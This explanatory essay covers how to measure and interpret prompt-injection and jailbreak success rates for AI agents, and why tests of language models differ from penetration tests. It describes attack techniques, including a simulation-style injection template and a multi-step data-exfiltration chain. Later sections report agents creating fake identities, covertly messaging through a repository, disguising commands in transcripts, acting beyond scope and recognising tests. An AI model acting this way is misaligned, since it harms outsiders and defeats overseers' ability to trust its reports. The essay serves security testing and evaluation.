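An attack email that caused a leak in 6 of 50 runs has an estimated success rate of 12 per cent. Another 50 runs of the same email might produce three leaks or ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 5 to 24 per cent. With 600 leaks in 5,000 runs, the estimate would still be 12 per cent, but the interval would narrow to about 11 to 13 per cent. Readers therefore need the number of runs as well as the percentage to judge how precise the estimate is.

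### The attacker's chances and the tester's

Even a low rate can be dangerous, because attackers can try again. Success within k attempts is the probability that at least one of k tries at the same goal succeeds. It can be worked out from the success rate of a single try:

1. Let p be the probability that one try succeeds. The try fails with probability 1 − p.
2. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k.
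3. In every other case at least one try succeeds, so success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose the company improves the office assistant until the supplier's email works in only 0.5 per cent of runs. An attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 per cent. With 1,000 tries, the probability is over 99 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no leak and missing the flaw.

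| Attempts | At least one leak | No leak | Upper 95% bound if there is no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 95.1% | 26% |
| 100 | 39% | 61% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 78% | 22% | 1.0% |
| 600 | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The upper 95 per cent bound is the highest success rate not ruled out by a test in which every attempt failed. For n attempts, it is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 100 attempts the bound is 2.95 per cent, because if the true rate were any higher, 100 failures in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. When n is large, 3/n is a good approximation.

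After 100 attempts without a leak, the tester can say that this attack probably works less than about 3 per cent of the time. That limit is six times the actual rate in the example, at which a 95 per cent chance of seeing the leak at least once takes about 600 attempts. Since the tester doesn't know the true rate in advance, it is practical to decide what rate would be unacceptable and plan enough attempts to be likely to detect it.

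The same calculation applies to published tests in which no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3 per cent. That is a strong result, but it does not rule out a flaw that an attacker would probably find in a few hundred tries.

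A bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test. For an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, the formula puts the upper bound at 0.05 per cent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, warned that those failed attempts gave "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. They are good evidence of how rarely the people who made them would succeed, but much weaker evidence of how rarely a more skilled attacker would.

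### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes every try has the same probability of success and that no try influences another. Identical tries against a deterministic assistant, for example, would all have the same result.

An attacker who sends 100 copies of the supplier's email to one mailbox would not get 100 independent tries either. The employee would probably notice, and earlier copies might change how the model handles later ones. Sending one copy to each of 100 employees avoids both problems, but their mailboxes and files differ, so p is no longer the same for every try.

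The formula also does not fit attackers who learn from each refusal. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested frontier models with attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. These attacks produced nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Further rewriting added little, so applying the formula to the early success rate would have overestimated the benefit of later rounds. Fixed tricks such as ciphers and role-play templates succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. AI4I calls these tricks almost fully neutralised, but a 0.2 per cent success rate would still mean about 100 successes per model.

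AI4I also argues that small rates matter at scale, because a system with millions of interactions a day would produce a steady stream of harmful outputs. But most interactions are not attacks, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats only a fraction of incoming prompts as harmful. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed, a million prompts a day would produce about five successful attacks. That is far fewer than the 5,000 there would be if every prompt were an attack, but five leaked price lists a day would still be a serious problem.

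### Why an average can hide the risk

Success rates usually average over many prompts, and the same average can describe very different systems. Suppose a test uses 100 attack prompts and 10 per cent succeed on the first try. This could mean that every prompt works 10 per cent of the time, or that 10 prompts always work and the other 90 never do. Repeating each prompt can distinguish the two cases, because prompts that failed at first can succeed later only in the first case.

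| How success is spread over the prompts | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 10% of the time | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| Most prompts work rarely, some often | 10% | 45% | 72% |
| 10% of prompts always work, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The percentages show the share of prompts that have worked at least once. The middle row uses a Beta distribution (parameters 0.5 and 4.5), which is a standard way to describe probabilities that vary from case to case. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* also uses a Beta distribution. When the chance of success varies between prompts, extra tries keep adding prompts that work, but more and more slowly, because the remaining prompts are the least likely to work.

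In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how repeating attacks affects their success rate against an agent. The agent ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and faced indirect prompt injections with five malicious goals, including running a harmful program and passing on a login code. The average success rate was 57 per cent on a single attempt and 80 per cent when CAISI repeated each attack 25 times.

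If every attack had worked 57 per cent of the time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The rate reached only 80 per cent, so some combinations of task and attack must have failed almost every time. The mildest of the five goals was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most severe was to send out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI found lower success rates for stealing large amounts of data but warned against dismissing that risk, since the damage would be much greater. It recommends reporting the success rate for each goal as well as the average.

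Uneven success across prompts also affects how testers should use a limited number of runs. Suppose a tester has 600 runs, and 10 per cent of possible prompts always work while the rest never do. Trying 600 different prompts once each would reveal about 60 that work. Repeating six prompts 100 times each would find nothing in 53 per cent of tests (0.9 to the sixth power). A sensible plan is to try many different attacks first, then repeat the near misses and the attacks on the most damaging goals.

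### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Some developers now publish results for different numbers of attempts in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests at its release. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, breaks down prompt injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for the previous model from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column below shows the formula's prediction if every attack had the same chance of success on every try.

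| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The formula's prediction is slightly too high at ten attempts and far too high at 100. The most likely explanation is that some of the attack goals are much harder to reach than others. A company that knew only the 4.7 per cent figure would overestimate the risk from a persistent attacker if it used the formula, and badly underestimate it if it ignored repeated attempts.

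The results also depend on where the agent works, so no single number can describe Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection. When the model operated a computer screen with extra safeguards, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1 per cent of the time. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, even without the safeguards.

Not every developer reported such figures in mid-2026. A later VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks on connected services. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Readers could not use these documents to rank the models by resistance to repeated attacks.

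### What a success rate estimates

Even two percentages from the same study may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft give a medical example in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose 65 per cent of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40 per cent survive for three years on the old one. Comparing those figures is meaningless, however many patients took part.

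The observed survival rate estimates a quantity called the estimand, such as the probability that a typical patient survives three years. An attack success rate also estimates a probability, but red teamers often don't specify which one. Chouldechova and colleagues say that a tester has to define what counts as success, which goals an attacker might have and how often each occurs, and what the attacker can do and know. They call these three parts a probabilistic threat model.

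Two attack success rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the probabilities they estimate and each test measures its own probability accurately. The first condition is easy to overlook because of the name "attack success rate". In most studies, it means the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked, so allowing more attempts per goal raises the rate without improving the attack.

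Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for GCG, the gradient-based suffix search. Both figures are for Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model. The study's method leaves the prompt unchanged and varies how the model samples its tokens. For each request, Huang and colleagues generated eight responses with each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, or 392 responses in total. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search but generated only one response, from the final suffix.

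The 0.89 is thus the result for the best of 392 responses, and the 0.31 is for a single response. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries alone gave the new method a large advantage. The published figures therefore do not establish which method is better. A fairer comparison would also have given GCG 392 tries, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

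Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment to test whether the sampling settings mattered. They generated 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each combination of settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, rising only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries increased clearly with temperature.

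The difference arose because higher temperatures affected requests unevenly. Many that had often worked became less reliable, while others went from almost never working to working occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the success rate over 49 tries rose because a request that works occasionally then counts as much as one that works every time. Most of the apparent effect of the sampling settings came from combining them with repeated tries. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response rate rose more noticeably, so temperature did have some direct effect there.

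Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from another study, without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 88 per cent on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who tests a new jailbreak with 50 tries should first check how often sending the plain request 50 times produces a harmful response.

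Many of those 160 "harmful" requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the providers' rules don't forbid on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly break it for one, would be borderline for seven and would clearly be allowed for two. A high success rate on such a list is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

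These models are all old, and current ones would give different percentages. The comparison would still be flawed, because if a model's responses vary, the most harmful of 392 will look worse than a single one.

Monteuuis and colleagues distinguish success on at least one of k tries from success on all of them. An attack that works 12 per cent of the time has a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of succeeding on all five. The first figure matters to a thief who needs one copy of the price list, and the second to a developer who wants an attack that reliably demonstrates the flaw. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving less credit for successes that took more steps, because the standard rate counts a jailbreak that worked immediately the same as one that used every step the attacker was allowed. Its score combines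 frequency and effort in one number, so it cannot replace a table of results by number of attempts.

### When the judge is wrong

The fourth working assumption of penetration testing, that success is plain to see, often fails when a person or a model has to decide whether a reply is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of the judge's mistakes on the reported rate:

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

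- E(ASR) is the attack success rate that the judge will report on average.
- α is the true success rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

Suppose the true success rate is 1 per cent, and the judge flags 90 per cent of real successes but also 5 per cent of failures. In 10,000 attempts, it flags 90 of the 100 real successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures. The reported rate is 585 in 10,000, or 5.85 per cent, almost six times the true rate, and only 15 per cent of the flagged responses are real successes.

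Such a judge can also hide an improvement. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5 per cent, the reported rate falls only to about 5.4 per cent, because most of it was error from the start. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can turn the formula round:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the true rate of 1 per cent. But if the tester estimates the false positive rate at 5.5 per cent instead of 5, the result drops to 0.4 per cent. When successes are rare, it is safer for people to read every flagged response, plus a sample of the others to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

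A comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the same judge scores both, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so it reports 46 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second. They also cite a real case, a 2024 study in which the choice of judge determined which model looked safer. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 per cent.

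Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of a judge wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless responses when each goal gets 50 tries. If the errors are independent, the judge will report success for 39.5 per cent of goals even if no attack works. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the figure would be 92 per cent. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may therefore be useless for measuring success within 50 attempts.

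### One hundred answers to the same request

The study by Nguyen and colleagues, from October 2026, also tested repetition and judging together. They sent 50 plainly harmful requests, such as one for a guide to identity theft, to Llama 2 7B Chat. They used no jailbreak and generated 100 answers to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. Three automated judges then decided for how many requests the model had given at least one harmful answer:

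| Judge | One answer per request | 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, a language model with written criteria | 0% | 50% |

Every judge rated the model safe when it gave one answer per request, but when it gave 100, the share of requests judged successful ranged from half to all, depending on the judge. The phrase search counts any answer without a listed refusal as a success, even if the text is incoherent. An informal manual check found a harmful answer for about 42 per cent of requests, which suggests that Qwen3-30B was the most accurate judge.

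The test of single answers produced no successes in 50 attempts, but this did not contradict the later failures, because it leaves an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on the average success rate. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 tries. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They present this as a hypothesis because their evidence comes from one small, old model and from judges whose accuracy they had not checked independently.

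The same study shows that the choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. Translating requests into less common languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had the highest success rate of eight attacks when phrase search was the judge, averaging 96 per cent over three models. It had the lowest, 2.7 per cent, when Qwen3-30B was the judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which was not a refusal but did not help the attacker.

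Changing the number of tries had a similar effect on two other attacks, one that asks the model for a fictional story within a story and one that keeps rewording the request. On the model Vicuna, the rewording attack had a success rate of 64 per cent with up to 25 responses, while the story attack had a rate of 32 per cent with only one. When each could use up to five responses, the story attack's rate rose to 66 per cent and the rewording attack's fell to 16 per cent. The new limit also reduced the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

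### Is one success enough?

A security tester might object that this counting is unnecessary. If the supplier's email has caused even one leak of the price list, the assistant has a flaw that the company should repair, whatever the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept part of this argument. They describe much red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" that produces valuable examples of failure, and they do not think all of it should produce measurements.

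One confirmed leak proves that the assistant can leak, provided the judge was right. It can also be enough to make a decision. Willison advises against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, and following that advice doesn't require a precise success rate.

However, a single success is a poor measure of risk. It could come from an attack that works half the time or one that works once in 10,000 tries, and a company with limited time should probably deal with the more reliable attack first. A single success also can't show which of two safeguards is better, or whether a rare failure will become common when the assistant handles thousands of emails a day. To make these decisions, the company needs the success rate and an estimate of how often attackers will try and how much damage each success would do.

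A useful finding for the office assistant might read: "We sent the same email in 600 runs, each on a fresh copy of the mailbox and files. The mail log confirmed that part of the price list reached an outside address in three runs." This proves the flaw exists and gives an estimated rate of 0.5 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 1.5 per cent.

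## What is attacked: the model, the application and the agent

The result of three leaks in 600 runs applies only to one email, sent by one route with one aim. To judge the whole assistant, a tester also has to know the other routes. Penetration testers assume they can list these routes. The office assistant's parts are easy to list, but most of them feed text to the model, and it is much harder to list everyone who can write that text.

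### The office assistant, layer by layer

The table divides the assistant into eight layers. It includes memory that lasts between sessions and contact with other agents, two features a company might add later.

| Layer | Who can write to it or change it | Which practice tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider, and anyone whose text gets into the training data | Adversarial ML testing and AI red teaming |
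| System prompt | The company's developers | AI red teaming |
| Retrieved emails and files | Anyone who can email the employee or edit a company file | AI red teaming |
| Memory | The assistant, drawing on text from every other source | AI red teaming over several sessions |
| Tools and their descriptions | The company's developers or an outside supplier | Penetration testing for the code, AI red teaming for the descriptions |
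| Permissions | The company's administrators | Penetration testing, and AI red teaming for what the model does with them |
| Other agents | Their operators, and anyone who can influence those agents | AI red teaming of the assembled system |
| Ordinary software | The company's developers and suppliers | Penetration testing |

Of the three, the company has the least control over the model. The provider can send a request to a different model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when users ask Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. A tester whose prompts avoid those topics would not test the second model.

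A model's attack surface also depends on what it can read. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes a test by Microsoft's red team of a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. Larger models can often read text in encodings such as base64, which smaller models may not understand. Replacing a small model with a larger one can therefore give attackers a new route even if the rest of the application stays the same.

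Tool descriptions, the short texts in the context that explain what each tool does, are easy to overlook. If the company installs a calendar tool from an outside supplier, that supplier's description may be in the context even when the employee only wants help with email. A penetration tester could check the tool's code thoroughly and still miss an attack written into its description.

An agent's memory can preserve an attack. Agents on long tasks often use compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and the summary replaces the full text. If a planted instruction gets into the summary, it can keep influencing the agent after the email that carried it has left the context. A test that starts every run with an empty memory would not detect this.

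Permissions limit the damage an attack can do. Ordinary software can undermine all the other layers, as an outdated video component did in Microsoft's tests.

A company can list these layers, so the third assumption of penetration testing partly holds. The difficulty is how many ways the layers can interact. The help page's search box queries one database, so a flaw there can expose only what the server's database account can read. In the assistant, all sources of text enter the same context, and from there the model can call any tool. Five sources of text and four harmful actions make 20 combinations. A web search tool would add a sixth source and four more combinations, and anyone who can publish a web page could then supply text to the model.

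### SQL injection and indirect prompt injection

Like the attack on the search box, the planted email passes off data as a command. The parameterised query that repaired the search box works in three steps:

1. The server gives the database a command with a gap where the search term belongs.
2. The database works out the structure of the command, such as which table to read and which column to search.
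3. The database puts the search term, which the server has sent separately, into the gap as a value.

The search term cannot change a structure that the database has already fixed, so an apostrophe in it is just an apostrophe.

A language model has no equivalent of the second step, because it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Developers can mark where an email begins and train the model to ignore instructions after that point, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

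Better markers would not solve the whole problem, because an email is supposed to influence what the assistant does. The assistant looks up the purchase order because the supplier asked about the delivery date. A colleague might write "please send the supplier our revised order", and the employee would probably want the assistant to do it. A search term should never change a database command, but the assistant should act on some requests in an email and ignore others.

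The difference in permissions is smaller, because SQL injection also exploits permissions that a program legitimately holds. The help page could reveal the conversations only because the web server's database account had access to them. But the help page never needs those conversations, so an administrator could block the access without harming the service, whereas the assistant needs to open company files and write to outsiders for its ordinary work. Designs that limit an agent's permissions can reduce the harm, but each tool call in the attack may still look like something the employee wanted. The access log would show only that an authorised user's assistant had opened a file and sent a message.

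### A chain across several layers

Attackers can also combine weaknesses that look minor or harmless on their own. Microsoft's red team did this in one of its operations:

1. The testers wrote prompt injections in languages that are rare in training data and used them to find out which internal functions the application had.
2. They planted an instruction in content that the model would read, which made it write a script that used those functions.
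3. The script ran and sent private user data out of the system.

Testing a single layer could easily have missed this. A tester who used only the chat window might have reported that the model reveals the names of internal functions, which many companies would consider a minor leak. An offline test of the model might have produced the script, but nothing would have run it. A penetration tester who examined the functions might have found that they worked as designed. These outcomes are only likely, because the Microsoft paper does not report separate tests of each layer. It does warn that attacks on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that a team that ignores databases, input filters and cloud resources will probably miss important vulnerabilities.

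Penetration testers already look for combinations of vulnerabilities. In Microsoft's operation, however, the first two links in the attack chain were text that the testers wrote by hand, and neither depended on a programming error that a scanner could detect.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

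One scenario closely resembles the office assistant. A user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and one message in the mailbox is a fake advertisement written by the attacker. The attacker wants the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would then miss the deadline without knowing anything had gone wrong.

An attack usually had to be concealed in this way to count as a success. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program's check, so an attack there could count as a success even if the agent told the user about it.

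Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate.

The concealment condition lowers these figures considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its final reply passed the second check in about 53 per cent of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in about 24 per cent of the cases where it took the harmful action. Concealment is essential to the harm of a missed deadline but matters less for the price list, which has already left the company by the time the employee reads the reply. A tester interested in leaks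 should therefore count every harmful action, which would roughly double Gemini's rate and quadruple Claude's.

The choice of denominator also lowers the rates. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The published rates count the rest as failures, which most of them probably were, although nobody judged them. Among submitted attacks, 12.8 per cent succeeded.

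Attackers in the competition had more information than a stranger sending an email would. They could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn. That description is too strong, because the rates average over participants of very different skill, and an expert could do better. The attackers also had only one turn per attempt, so they could not adapt to the agent's response within a conversation.

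After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while none of those that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. It presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, so that the planted text looks like a setting the model should obey. Two of the three strategies that transferred best imitate either the formatting around instructions or messages from the user and the assistant. These two strategies succeeded around 30 per cent of the time in the reruns, which is direct evidence that markers do not separate instructions from data the way a parameterised query does.

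*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by NIST's CAISI, emphasises how sharply the models differed and suggests that such results can help companies choose among them. CAISI helped to analyse the data, so its account is not an independent check. It also notes that more capable models were not uniformly harder to attack. Without this finding, a company might assume that buying the most capable model for the office assistant would also reduce the risk.

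### Newer models and indirect attacks

The models in the competition are now at least a generation old. More recent results show lower attack success rates on some tests, but attacks that arrive through tools and documents still succeed much more often than attacks through the chat window. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, which were written by another OpenAI model, and on 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks.

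In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the next model, GPT-6 Sol. It resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, so about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about 1 in 35 indirect ones. The two tests use different attacks, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. Still, a red team that worked only in the assistant's chat window would probably get far too favourable an impression of its security.

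Some tests of current models find no successful attacks, as in the 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5, while others find many more weaknesses. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. According to PromptArmor, its attacks succeed against frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which no other known benchmark had successfully attacked. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but it says it verifies success with fixed rules instead of using a model to judge it, which removes one common source of error.

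### Targets that act on outsiders

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, agents invented false identities to persuade strangers to help them. A web server will not do this, though it may crash or leak data under attack, and a faulty one can pass requests on to other systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

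In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent left public messages explaining how to use its accounts, and later agents found and followed these instructions.

The incident at OpenAI was much larger. Tens of thousands of agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal repository. Agents turned the repository into a message board by creating folders in its cache, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the independent evaluator METR.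 Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the benchmark was scored.

The message board shows why listing a system's parts is not enough. Anyone scoping that test would have included the repository, but probably as a source of software and not as a way for agents to communicate.

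Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar accidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, but did not discover the fourth, from January 2026, until August.

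In all these cases the agents had been given hacking tasks and ran without their usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about how an office assistant would behave. They do show that an AI red team must restrain the target as well as the testers, whereas the rules of engagement for a penetration test restrain only the testers. If the planted email works in a test of the assistant, the assistant will send a real message, so the testers need a fake price list, an outside address they control, and a block on messages to anyone else. AISI concluded that containment should not rely on the model to stay within its limits.

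Agents may also tamper with the evidence of what they did. Some of OpenAI's agents learned to show one command in their transcripts while running another. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though all were small. A tester of the office assistant should therefore check the mail server's own log, which the assistant cannot edit, instead of relying on the transcript.

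### Models that recognise a test

Clues in a model's context that it is being tested can change its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to the July incident, distinguishes two kinds of recognition. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test exaggerates the danger. If the model instead suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may behave unusually well and appear safer than it is.

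Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified target. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and how often its reasoning stated that the results of its tool calls were fabricated:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
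| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret because the model might have acted differently if it had treated the tool results as real. That explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, since it seldom called its tool results fabricated and described the services it reached as real more often than as simulated.

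The low rates for the newer Claude models are also uncertain. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs, but its successors did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the successors had become safer or merely better at recognising the test.

Models appear to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026), an analysis of the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, cites measurements Anthropic made using tools that examine a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, investigators linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers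 cannot correct the safety results for it.

Asking the model what it would do is not a reliable alternative, because a model can answer correctly and still attack. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July attack with simulated tools, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more of this evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

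Ordinary software can also behave differently under test. For example, some malware stays inactive when it detects an analyst's computer, but only because a programmer wrote code to make it do so. A language model can recognise a test without being programmed to, and this ability can't be removed by finding and deleting a line of code.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated, partly because the same claim appears in some models' reasoning in real use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If the office assistant ignores the planted email in a mailbox with five messages and a supplier called Example Ltd, the testers cannot be sure that it would ignore the same email in real use. A copy of a real mailbox, with its old newsletters and half-finished conversations, would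 contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

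## Why fixes stay partial and clean results go out of date

Suppose the testers use a realistic mailbox, and the supplier's email still causes three leaks in 600 runs. The company has to repair the assistant and decide how long it can trust the next clean result. Two assumptions that penetration testers make are much weaker for a language model: that a finding has a cause someone can locate and repair, and that a result holds until the system changes.

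### Repairing the help page and repairing the model

Replacing one line of code removed the flaw in the help page. The usual remedies for a model make an attack less likely to work without removing its cause:

| Remedy | What it changes | Why a reworded email may still work |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The context, for example a line in the system prompt about ignoring requests in emails | The line makes the forbidden tool call less probable but cannot rule it out |
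| Retraining | The numbers inside the model, using examples of attacks with safe responses | The examples cover only some of the ways to write an attack |
| A filter | Nothing in the model; a separate classifier checks its input or output | The classifier is a trained model too, and attackers can look for wording that it labels harmless |

The company can add instructions or a filter itself, but it rents the model, so it usually has to leave retraining to the provider.

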